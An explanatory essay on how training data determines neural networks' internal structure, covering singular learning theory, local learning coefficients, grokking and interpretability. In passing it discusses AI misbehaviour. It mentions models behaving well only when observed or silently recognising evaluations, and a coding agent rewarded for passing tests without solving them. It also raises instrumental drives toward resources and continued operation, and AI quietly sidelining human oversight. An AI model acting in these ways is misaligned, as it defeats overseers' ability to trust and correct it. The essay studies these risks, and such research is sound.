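# How training data determines the internal structure of neural networks

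## The question and why it matters for alignment

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. The network turns an input, such as a picture or text, into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed operation to the sums. The last layer gives the output, which in a language model is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Designers choose the number of layers and how they connect, but training sets the weights, which start out random.

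Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, and that measure is the loss. For a language model it is the average, over the training text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, it scores 0.69 on it; at one in a hundred it scores 4.6. The usual training procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small random batch of examples, works out for each weight which direction of change would lower the loss on that batch, and moves all the weights a little way in that direction:

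$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla \ell_B(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights, $\ell_B$ for the loss on the batch and $\eta$ for the step size. Developers repeat the step many thousands of times. Researchers often picture the process as a walk downhill on a "loss landscape", in which every possible setting of the weights is a point and the loss is its height.

This procedure does not specify how the network should arrive at its answers, but researchers have found parts with recognisable functions inside trained networks. Many language models, for instance, contain an induction circuit, a group of components that continues a sequence by copying whatever followed the same token earlier. When "Mrs" appears a second time in a story about Mrs Dalloway, the circuit leads the model to predict "Dalloway". A trained network's internal structure is the set of algorithms and representations it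 uses to compute its outputs, which nobody designs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says such systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his co-founder Chris Olah.

Developers shape a neural network mainly through the data distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different examples appear in training. For large models, nobody can predict from the data distribution which internal structure will form or how the network will generalise, meaning how it will behave on inputs it was not trained on. Developers can forecast the loss quite well from the size of the model and the amount of data, but they can't infer from that forecast most of what people want to know about the finished system.

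### From data to behaviour

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) put this question at the centre of AI alignment in *You Are What You Eat*, a position paper that reports no experiments of its own. They define alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants it to do. They argue that developers align models by shaping training data, which shapes the models' internal structure, which in turn determines how the models behave in new situations. Controlling that behaviour therefore requires understanding both steps.

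The argument starts from underspecification, which means that several solutions fit the training data equally well. Suppose a developer trains a network to pick the largest number in a list, but every training list is in ascending order. "Pick the largest number" and "pick the last number" both have zero loss, and no further ascending list can distinguish them. They differ only out of distribution, on kinds of lists that training left out. Given the list 3, 9, 4, for example, a network that picks the largest number answers 9, while one that picks the last answers 4.

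There is little doubt that such ties exist, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite half a dozen studies of networks with many low-loss settings of the weights. But many of those settings differ only trivially. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function. The argument requires that tied solutions behave differently on some inputs and that SGD reaches different ones in practice. A large language model also trains on trillions of tokens, which contain many equivalents of an unsorted list. How much ambiguity remains at that scale is an empirical question, and the paper gives no estimate.

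The next claim is that differences in generalisation arise from differences in internal algorithms and representations. This is partly a truism, since two networks that give different answers to the same input must compute something differently. The substantive claim is that internal structure can be described at a level coarse enough for people to understand and fine enough to predict what a model will do. The evidence comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work that found circuits for particular grammatical tasks, internal activity corresponding to individual people, emotions and programming concepts, and structures that seem to carry out mathematical operations. They expect that a network's algorithms will often resemble collections of partial programs and rules of thumb rather than clean programs, and they concede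 that the connection between structure and generalisation "remains to be mathematically clarified". This connection is probably the weakest part of the argument, because knowing which circuits a network contains does not yet let anyone predict which one will determine its output on an unusual input.

Developers today align a model after pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge body of general text, by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers and further training favours the kind they preferred. In constitutional AI, a model judges and revises answers according to written principles, and those judgments supply much of the training signal. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hold that all these methods work by changing the effective data distribution. None of them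 writes a value or a rule directly into the network. The qualifier "effective" matters because in RLHF the model generates the examples and a score determines how each one changes the weights, which differs from replacing one collection of text with another. I think the claim still holds in the looser sense that developers change what goes into training and hope that the right structure results.

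There is fair evidence that the hope can fail. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite research in which a little further training undid a model's safety fine-tuning, and they infer that the fine-tuning had produced shallow structures that are easy to disrupt. More recently, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly available models whose developers had tried to make them forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, a difference that an ordinary quiz would not detect.

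If all this is right, two models can agree on every test and still behave differently on new inputs, so passing tests on known inputs cannot guarantee how a model will behave on new ones. Testers can still use statistics to bound how often a model fails, provided that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs it will meet in use. They can also test unusual cases they think of, such as unsorted lists. But a general-purpose system in wide use meets situations that nobody listed beforehand. A capable model may also be able to tell a test from real use, and its behaviour in tests it recognises is poor evidence of its behaviour elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model as a pair, one to describe a piece of internal activity in words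 and the other to rebuild the activity from the description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but did not write this in its output.

### When the data is right and the result is wrong

The obvious remedy for the ties described so far is better data. Adding the unsorted lists, for example, rules out "pick the last number". Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that better data may not be enough.

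In one thought experiment, a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications together single out one way of behaving, and this aligned behaviour has a lower loss than any other. A network needs a lot of machinery to follow it, since human values are full of contingent rules, edge cases and fine distinctions. A cruder strategy might comply on most of the training inputs with much less machinery and a slightly higher loss. According to singular learning theory, the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's account of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks, the simpler strategy can win over the more accurate one when data is limited. The accurate one prevails with enough data, but the theory does not guarantee that any actual training run has enough. Developers may worsen the problem if they later compress the model to run on a phone or a robot, because compression gives up some accuracy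 for simplicity.

Some of the simple patterns in the data may be dangerous in themselves. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues mention instrumental convergence, the idea that things like resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a model could learn to seek them whatever its developers intended. Another example is the "Queen's dilemma" of Daniel Murfet, one of the contributors. A system much more capable than people might learn the pattern that human decisions are comparatively poor, and come to sideline human input without ever openly contradicting it. People would still formally oversee the system, but their oversight would have no real effect.

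How seriously to take this depends on whether aligned behaviour really is the more complicated solution, which nobody has measured. For many tasks it is "reasonable to expect" that shortcuts exist, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues write. But aligned behaviour can also be the simpler solution. A model that behaves well only under observation needs some way to detect observation, which would be unnecessary for a model that always behaves well. A more basic shortcut, such as telling people whatever they are likely to approve of, requires no such detector and seems more worrying.

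### Reading structure and writing it

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues propose two lines of research. Interpretability, which they describe as learning to read, means working out what structure a trained model contains. They want to base this on a mathematical theory of generalisation instead of case-by-case inspection. Patterning, or learning to write, means choosing training data so that a desired internal structure forms. Fine-tuning already does this, but without knowing how the data affects the structure. They aim to learn which patterns go into the data and what each one does to the model, and so move gradually from indirect to direct programming of behaviour.

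Reinforcement learning makes both harder. In ordinary pretraining the data is fixed, but an agent that learns by acting and collecting rewards helps produce its own data. If a coding agent happens to find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem and is rewarded for it, it will use the trick more often, and its later training data will contain more examples of the trick. Much of the existing theory assumes that examples are drawn independently from a fixed source, so it does not cover this case as it stands. According to the paper, this kind of training may also produce representations that people find harder to interpret.

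### Progress without a theory

Machine learning has advanced with hardly any theory of how structure relates to generalisation, and trial and error may be enough for alignment too. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue against this using the history of the steam engine. Tinkerers developed the early engines, but as engineers raised pressures and temperatures, people died in accidents, the British and French governments investigated, and safety came to require a deeper understanding of thermodynamics. They argue that nuclear reactors could not run safely at all without such foundations. The analogy has some force for AI systems that will operate far outside the conditions of their training. However, it leaves out safety valves, pressure tests and inspections, which made boilers safer without requiring a complete theory of heat.

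A more direct challenge came a year later in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained four language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only what the training text contained about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added artificial documents to ordinary text, making up about one per cent of the total. These documents described AI systems in high-stakes situations, acting badly in one model's training text and well in the other's. All four models then answered 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with one aligned and one misaligned action. The artificial documents matched the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the other 1,503. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training,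 the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The advantage persisted after all four models had gone through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with added documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. General ability fell by at most four percentage points on average across seven benchmarks, and adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit.

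This large effect was produced without any theory of internal structure, which counts against any strong claim that developers can do nothing useful until they have one. It also supports much of the position paper, since it is about as clear a demonstration as exists that the data distribution shapes how a model behaves. But it leaves open the part about internal structure. The models chose between two written options, so the scores measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what an agent does over hours of work with real tools. The held-back questions drew on different source texts, but the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote both sets in the same format. This is another case of underspecification, since a model with a general disposition to behave well would score 9%, but so might one that had learned to prefer options phrased like the good endings in its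 training documents.

Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions most often of the four before post-training, but less often than the model trained on ordinary text afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. They also report that adding such documents in other ways leaves a lasting increase in misalignment. Similar material can apparently help or harm depending on how it enters training, and a theory that links data to structure should predict which.

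The case for experiment has since grown stronger. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude search the literature, propose methods and data, and train other models against public benchmarks for ten categories of alignment failure, such as privacy violations. Claude found fixes for all ten that did not degrade the models' capabilities. So trial and error works where a failure has a good benchmark, and AI models can now carry it out. But the result has little bearing on the failures the position paper is about, which have no benchmark yet.

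### How much understanding is possible

The opposite objection is that the understanding Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call for may be unattainable, and that work on guardrails and policy would then do more good. They reply that simple tools have already found rich, interpretable structure in large language models, and that larger models might be easier to interpret if their extra capacity lets them learn simpler, more widely shared representations. They also quote the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1926 that the inside of a star seems less accessible than anything else in the universe, but studied it anyway. Still, they grant that the understanding needed for safety may well be intractable, which is a large concession because they also call it necessary.

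Later events give the doubters some support. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Neel Nanda explained why his team at Google DeepMind had given up on ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of work it could check against concrete safety tasks on existing models. Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now favours research likely to matter for safety immediately or within six to 18 months. The change is partly due to urgency, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and Anthropic has had to investigate real incidents in which its models misbehaved. But a complete account of a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult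 to get, while translating internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors built on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

Two of the best-equipped teams in the field have thus concluded that fully explaining networks is too slow for what they need now. Their conclusion is evidence about how long full explanation takes and how much work it needs, more than about whether it is possible, and Anthropic's team is continuing basic research on generalisation. Nick Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire that he presents as a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks tangle unrelated concepts together. He and others had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1,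 an older image model. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, he now finds that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If he is right, reading a network is more feasible than it looked. His result also shows that data alone does not determine internal structure, since changing the architecture changed the structure. But being able to interpret individual neurons is still some way from being able to predict how the whole network will generalise.

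Timaeus, founded in 2023, has done much of the work on the question so far. In June 2026 it joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to form a nonprofit, Sequent, which soon changed its name to Resolution. The funder Coefficient Giving has since awarded Resolution a $160 million grant, of which $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. Resolution's goal for the theory of deep learning is more modest than the position paper might suggest. It wants a better understanding but is "not aiming at a complete understanding", and it hopes to use what it learns to change how developers train their models.

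## How training data selects among solutions in singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe has worked for more than two decades on the statistics of models, including neural networks, in which many settings of the weights do equally well. Classical statistics mostly assumes a single best setting, with the loss rising around it in every direction. Many neural networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling all the weights going into such a unit and halving those coming out leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. A solution is degenerate when its weights can change like this, in some directions, with little or no change in loss.

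That symmetry is uninteresting because every solution has it. Murfet explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) that the theory becomes interesting because different regions of the loss landscape have different symmetries, which reflect different ways of modelling the data. A network that follows a simple rule may leave many weights unused, so they can take almost any value, while a network that follows a complex rule needs most of its weights to be nearly right. Degeneracy can therefore measure how complex a solution is.

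### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory (SLT) measures degeneracy by volume. Take a solution and collect all the nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the solution's by less than some small tolerance $\varepsilon$. Call the volume they fill $V(\varepsilon)$. As the tolerance tightens, the volume shrinks, and for small tolerances it follows a power law, apart from a logarithmic factor that matters less:

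$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Halving the tolerance divides the volume by $2^\lambda$. For an ordinary bowl in $d$ weights, $\lambda = d/2$, which agrees with the classical practice of measuring complexity by counting weights. A degenerate solution has a lower $\lambda$, and $2\lambda$ acts as its effective number of weights.

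The data helps to set $\lambda$, as a model with a single weight shows. Suppose the model predicts that measurements scatter around a mean of $w^2$ with a standard deviation of one. If the true mean is $\mu$, the loss exceeds its minimum by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w^2-\mu)^2$$

When the true mean is 0, the excess is $w^4/2$, which is very flat near its minimum. It stays within a tolerance of 0.0001 for every weight between −0.119 and 0.119, a range about 0.24 wide. When the true mean is 1, the excess near $w = 1$ is roughly quadratic, $2(w-1)^2$, and the range within the same tolerance is only 0.014 wide, with a matching range around $w = -1$. Halving the tolerance narrows the range around 0 by 16% and the range around 1 by 29%, so the same model has $\lambda = 1/4$ on the first data distribution and $\lambda = 1/2$ on the second.

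These values follow the general rule that a loss growing as $x^{2k}$ has $\lambda = 1/(2k)$, which *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) also uses. In a real network, valleys of low loss cross in complicated ways, so nobody can read off the exponents. The value of $\lambda$ is still well defined there because Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities shows that a change of coordinates can turn the loss into a product of simple powers. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) reports that AI agents at Resolution formalised this theorem in the proof-checking language Lean in about a week in October 2026.

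### How the posterior weighs two solutions

Watanabe's main results concern Bayesian inference, which never settles on one setting of the weights. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over all settings, and after $n$ examples multiplies the probability of each setting by how well that setting predicted them. The result is the posterior. The share of it that falls in a region $U$ is proportional to

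$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-n\,\ell_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

where $\varphi$ is the prior and $\ell_n$ the average loss on the $n$ examples. The quantity $-\log Z_n(U)$ is the region's free energy, and a lower free energy means more probability. Around a solution $u$, Watanabe showed that

$$-\log Z_n(U) = n\,\ell_n(u) + \lambda(u)\log n + \text{smaller terms}$$

The second term comes from the volume. A setting whose loss is $1/n$ above the minimum is less probable than one at the minimum by a factor of $e$, and a setting much further above has almost no probability. So only settings with loss within about $1/n$ of the minimum contribute much, and by the power law they fill a volume proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of this volume is $\lambda \log n$, up to an additive constant.

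Now let two solutions compete. One is simple and less accurate, the other complex and more accurate. Write $\Delta\lambda$ for the gap in complexity and $\Delta\ell$ for the gap in loss, both positive. If the smaller terms cancel, subtracting one free energy from the other gives

$$\log\frac{p(\text{simple})}{p(\text{accurate})} \approx \Delta\lambda\,\log n - n\,\Delta\ell$$

and the simple solution has the greater probability for as long as

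$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}$$

This is internal model selection. If the complexity gap is 50 and the loss gap is 0.01, the ratio on the right is $50/0.01 = 5{,}000$. With natural logarithms, $n/\log n$ reaches that value near $n = 54{,}500$.

| Examples | Complexity term, for the simple solution | Loss term, for the accurate one | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 461 | 100 | +361 |
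| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | about 0 |
| 100,000 | 576 | 1,000 | −424 |

The more probable solution changes abruptly. Near the crossing point, about 1,100 extra examples shift the odds from about 150 to one in favour of the simple solution to 150 to one against it. The crossing point is also sensitive to the loss gap. With a gap of 0.001, the accurate solution becomes more probable only after roughly 670,000 examples.

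If the two losses are equal, the loss term vanishes, and more data of the same kind increases the odds in favour of the simple solution without limit, in proportion to $n^{\Delta\lambda}$. For example, "pick the largest number" and "pick the last number" give identical answers on the ascending lists, so adding more of these lists increasingly favours whichever rule lets the weights vary more without raising the loss.

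A developer can break such a tie by changing the distribution, even with rare examples, as long as there are enough of them. Suppose "pick the last number" is simpler by 50, but one list in a thousand is unsorted, and that rule's loss is higher by 5 on each unsorted list. The average loss gap is then 0.005. If the complexity gap doesn't change, the posterior switches to "pick the largest number" after about 117,000 lists, about 117 of them unsorted.

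### From the posterior to SGD

Bayesian inference would take far too much compute to train large networks, so people use SGD, which follows a single path from a random starting point and doesn't compute a posterior. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesise that, at each training step, SGD favours the same solutions as the posterior would at some sample size, and that this sample size grows during training. Nobody has proved this, and opinions differ on how plausible it is. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* thinks SGD and Bayesian inference are basically different learning algorithms, because SGD can only learn by local steps.

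Recent theory supports a weaker connection between SGD and the posterior. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, where the degeneracy of the loss landscape determines how easily the weights can move. Under its assumptions, which include large batches, any steady state that SGD reaches locally is a modified version of the posterior, concentrated more heavily on the regions SGD can reach. Training might therefore never find a solution that holds most of the posterior probability.

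Larsson studies how noisy gradient descent moves among solutions that all have zero loss. For example, the loss $x^4y^2$ is zero along two crossing lines, with an LLC of 1/2 on the line $y = 0$ and 1/4 on the line $x = 0$. His heuristic calculation suggests that the weights wander along $y = 0$ until they reach the crossing, then stay on $x = 0$, the more degenerate line. He derives a similar pull towards low LLC for a very general class of losses, but leaves open whether the process fully converges to the limit he describes. He also assumes noise that is the same in every direction, unlike the noise in real SGD. Because he compares only solutions with equal loss, his result doesn't show how SGD trades accuracy against simplicity.

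### A test on small transformers

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies that trade-off in small transformers, the type of network behind language models, with two layers and 2.65 million weights. Each training sequence contained 16 pairs of an input $x$, made up of eight numbers, and an output $y$. A hidden list of eight coefficients, called the "task", turned each $x$ into its $y$, with some random noise added. The network had to predict each $y$ from its $x$ and the pairs before it. The number of different tasks in the training data varied between runs, from 1 to 32,768, and one more run had an unlimited supply.

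A network can do this well in two ways. It can memorise the training tasks and work out which of them best fit the pairs so far, which gives the lowest possible loss on the training distribution but fails on new tasks. Or it can estimate the coefficients afresh each time by ridge regression, a standard statistical method, which is slightly less accurate on the training tasks but works on new ones. As the number of training tasks grows, memorising becomes more complex and its advantage in accuracy shrinks. Internal model selection therefore suggests that a network trained on few tasks should go straight to memorising. With an intermediate number, it should approach ridge regression and later switch to memorising, and with many, it should stay near ridge regression for a very long time.

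Training largely followed this pattern. Networks with up to 128 tasks ended up memorising, those with 362 or more ended near ridge regression, and those with 182 or 256 ended in between. For 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the network specialised. Carroll and colleagues also compared the networks' predictions on 512 sequences from a task that all of them had trained on, and found that the path to memorisation bent further towards ridge regression as the number of tasks rose towards the threshold.

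They estimated the LLC of the finished networks by sampling. For memorising networks, the LLC rose with the number of tasks, and it overtook the value for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the detour first appeared. Only the data varied, and the result is good evidence that loss and complexity both matter. But it confirms only the direction of the trends, since nobody predicted the training step at which a network would switch.

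Two results fit the theory less well. The LLC of the memorising networks stopped rising above 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect. More seriously, memorising has a lower loss than ridge regression for any finite number of tasks, so the posterior must eventually move to it, but networks trained on more tasks than the threshold never left ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether these networks lacked capacity or training time, or whether SGD differs from the posterior here.

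The free energy formula does not connect a solution's simplicity with whether people want it. The position paper raises the concern that a simple, misaligned strategy could beat a complex, aligned one. Here the simple solution was the desirable one, because it generalised, and further training on the same data destroyed it.

### Grokking

Sometimes the change goes the other way. In grokking, a network gets its training examples right early, does badly on held-out examples for a long time, and then quite suddenly generalises. The standard example is modular addition, in which a network learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime $p$. The memorising and generalising solutions both have nearly zero training loss, so if the generalising one has the lower LLC, the posterior should favour it.

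In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tracked the LLC in a two-layer network over 100 runs. The LLC rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on held-out examples rose sharply and training accuracy hardly changed. Although they calculated the LLC from the training data alone, it carried information about generalisation that training accuracy did not.

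They also derived formulas for $\lambda$, but these don't establish the ordering by themselves, so the measured curves are the better evidence for now. With $p = 53$ and 1,024 hidden units, as in the main experiment, the formulas give at most 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for a generic generalising one, the reverse of the expected order. The two values are hard to compare because the memorising one was calculated with the first layer frozen and counts only the weights after it. Cullen and colleagues also acknowledge that a generalising network that effectively uses fewer units would have a lower value.

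The main contribution of Cullen and colleagues is to separate which solution the posterior favours, which they determine using SLT, from when the network reaches it, which they attribute to the dynamics of SGD. Loosely describing SGD as "following the posterior" tends to blur this distinction. The amount of data stays fixed throughout a grokking run, so a growing sample size can't explain why the network switches solutions. The long delay before the switch shows that a network can spend thousands of steps in a solution that, according to SLT, the posterior favours less.

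The choice of examples can matter more than their number. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, trained a transformer on half of all sums modulo $p = 97$ and reproduced grokking. They then kept the network, settings and number of training examples the same, but split the sums so that $a+b$ and $b+a$ were either both in the training set or both held out. Grokking disappeared, and accuracy on the held-out half stayed low in ten runs with different splits. A random half contains at least one version of about three quarters of the sums, whereas the new split covers only half of them, so the network had less to learn from. The $n$ in the free energy formula counts independent draws from one distribution, and the raw number of examples can be a poor substitute for it.

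### Limits of the theory

The free energy formula becomes exact only as the number of examples goes to infinity. Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts the theorem but argues that with finite data the errors could be enormous in large models, perhaps exponential in the number of weights. He also objects that the limit requires the degeneracy to be exact. In the one-weight model, for example, if the true mean is 0.01 instead of 0, the minimum is ordinary and $\lambda$ is strictly 1/2. But setting $w = 0$ raises the loss by only 0.00005, which is too little to detect with fewer than roughly 20,000 examples. Below that number, the model behaves as if $\lambda$ were 1/4, so 1/4 is the more useful value.

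Defenders of the theory mostly treat this as an empirical question. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, writes that the main theorems hold up fairly well in practice with finite data. The example suggests that they can hold up if researchers measure $\lambda$ at the scale the data can resolve instead of at the mathematical limit, but it doesn't show how large the errors are in a network with billions of weights.

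For alignment there is a more awkward limitation. In SLT, $\lambda$ governs the error on fresh examples from the training distribution, and the whole concern is with inputs from a different one. Bushnaq tries to extend the theory to those. For a Bayesian learner that predicts yes-or-no labels, he proves that the total error over $N$ examples, measured in bits, is at most

$$C(w^*,\varepsilon) + N\varepsilon + \text{the total error of } w^*$$

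Here $w^*$ is any setting of the weights chosen for comparison, and $C$ is the number of bits needed to specify it. More precisely, $C$ is the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of weight space that produces outputs within $\varepsilon$ of those of $w^*$. The examples need not come from any fixed distribution, but the outputs must match on every possible input, whereas $\lambda$ requires only a small average error on the training distribution. For the list-reading network, the outputs must therefore match "pick the largest number" on unsorted lists too, and a smaller part of weight space meets this requirement.

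This is an advance, but a modest one for safety. The bound covers a learner that keeps receiving correct labels and updating on them. When circumstances change, such a learner could still make up to $C$ bits' worth of mistakes before correcting itself, and a deployed system may get no corrections at all. Bushnaq also leaves open how to estimate $C$ in practice.

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, made the most fundamental criticism in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). He grants that low $\lambda$ attracts posterior probability but denies that this explains why neural networks generalise, because a function with low $\lambda$ need not be simple. His counterexample is a polynomial model with 15 parameters that, he argues, favours needlessly complicated curves. The one-weight model shows the same problem more simply. If it predicts a mean of $1 - w^2$ instead of $w^2$, then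 $\lambda$ is 1/4 for a true mean of 1 and 1/2 for a true mean of 0, the reverse of its values in the original model. So $\lambda$ measures how precisely a particular model's weights must be set to represent an answer, which depends on how its designers chose to map weights to outputs.

Skalse thinks the explanation lies in that wiring. He argues that in real networks, simple functions take up exponentially more of weight space than complicated ones, and that SGD behaves roughly like picking at random among the weight settings that fit the data. He therefore does not dispute the step from Bayesian inference to SGD. He also thinks low $\lambda$ probably goes with simplicity in neural networks, but he regards this as an assumption that does not follow from SLT.

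Murfet conceded much of this in the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He wasn't sure that the polynomial worked as described, but he agreed that someone could build a model that did. In his view, SLT comes close to explaining how a model with far more weights than it needs can generalise. He said it does not explain why neural networks, among all such models, generalise on the kinds of data people care about, which he called an important open question. He thought the theory was valuable for "understanding phase transitions and emergent structure", and Skalse agreed that it would probably be useful there.

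## Measuring how internal structure depends on data

Nobody can yet calculate from the data which solution a transformer will reach, so researchers measure trained networks instead. The calculation is possible for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear operations such as ReLU between layers. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe and colleagues (2013) solved the training of these networks exactly for uncorrelated inputs and small starting weights of a convenient form.

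The solution starts from the covariance of inputs and outputs, a table showing how strongly each input goes with each output. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the table into separate patterns and gives each one a strength, its singular value $s$. The network learns each pattern independently of the others. If $u$ is the strength the pattern has reached in the network, then in suitable units of time

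$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

The strength $u$ of a pattern grows slowly at first, then speeds up, then levels off at $s$. A pattern that starts at strength $u_0$ reaches $s/2$ at time $\frac{1}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right)$. The logarithm changes little from one pattern to the next, so this time is roughly proportional to $1/s$.

Suppose a network learns to list the properties of a robin, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying or petals. With a starting strength of 0.001, the formula gives these times:

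| Pattern | Singular value | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|
| What the four have in common | 2.65 | 1.49 |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 2.15 |
| Robin versus salmon | 1.00 | 3.45 |
| Oak versus rose | 1.00 | 3.45 |

If the data also lists feathers for the robin and scales for the salmon, the singular value for that pair rises to 1.41 and the network learns the difference between them about a quarter sooner.

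*Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) notes that experiments have found similar behaviour in deep nonlinear networks. But a linear network, however deep, is equivalent to a single matrix, so it cannot contain competing algorithms such as memorising and copying. The rule "copy whatever followed this token last time" describes a relation between tokens and works for any token, so a table matching inputs to outputs does not capture it. The calculation also holds only if the patterns don't interfere with one another as the network learns them, which isn't guaranteed in a transformer.

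### Sampling around a trained network

Since nobody can calculate the LLC of a transformer directly, researchers estimate it by wandering around the trained weights $w^*$ and recording how much the loss rises. They draw settings $w$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

The first term favours low loss, and the second keeps the draws near $w^*$. The factor $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss counts, and $\gamma$ sets how strong the pull towards $w^*$ is. The estimate is the average rise in loss, rescaled:

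$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\langle \ell_n(w)\rangle - \ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

When the pull is weak, each direction adds what the definition requires, such as 1/2 where the loss rises quadratically.

To make the draws, researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with the pull and some deliberate random noise $\xi$ added:

$$w \leftarrow w - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\left[n\beta\,\nabla \ell_B(w) + \gamma(w-w^*)\right] + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi$$

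The method needs only gradients, so it runs on large networks. But its result can depend on $n\beta$, $\gamma$ and the step size $\eta$, which the user has to choose.

### Stages of training and types of attention head

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC throughout the training of a small language model with about 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. The researchers divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve briefly went flat, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

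| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which (bigrams) |
| 900–6,500 | It began to use word order and learned common sequences of three and four tokens (n-grams) |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads became induction heads, and the model began to make better use of its context |

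The last two rows describe how the induction circuit forms. A first-layer head marks each position with the token that came before it. A second-layer head then attends to a position marked with the current token and copies the token at that position.

Hoogland and colleagues needed a separate test for each row to find out what the model was learning, because the curve alone does not show this. They also found that the LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500. The theory of deep linear networks does not account for this fall, because in those networks complexity only grows as the network adds patterns. In a second small transformer, trained on linear regression, the LLC fell while many weights in the final normalisation layer shrank to zero. As this model became simpler, it also got worse at handling unusually large inputs.

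In the 2024 title, degeneracy "drives" development. The published version (2025) replaces "Drives" with "and", and the evidence is described as "suggestive" in its abstract. The more cautious wording is better, because changes in degeneracy coincided with changes in development, but nobody had intervened on degeneracy to see whether development changed.

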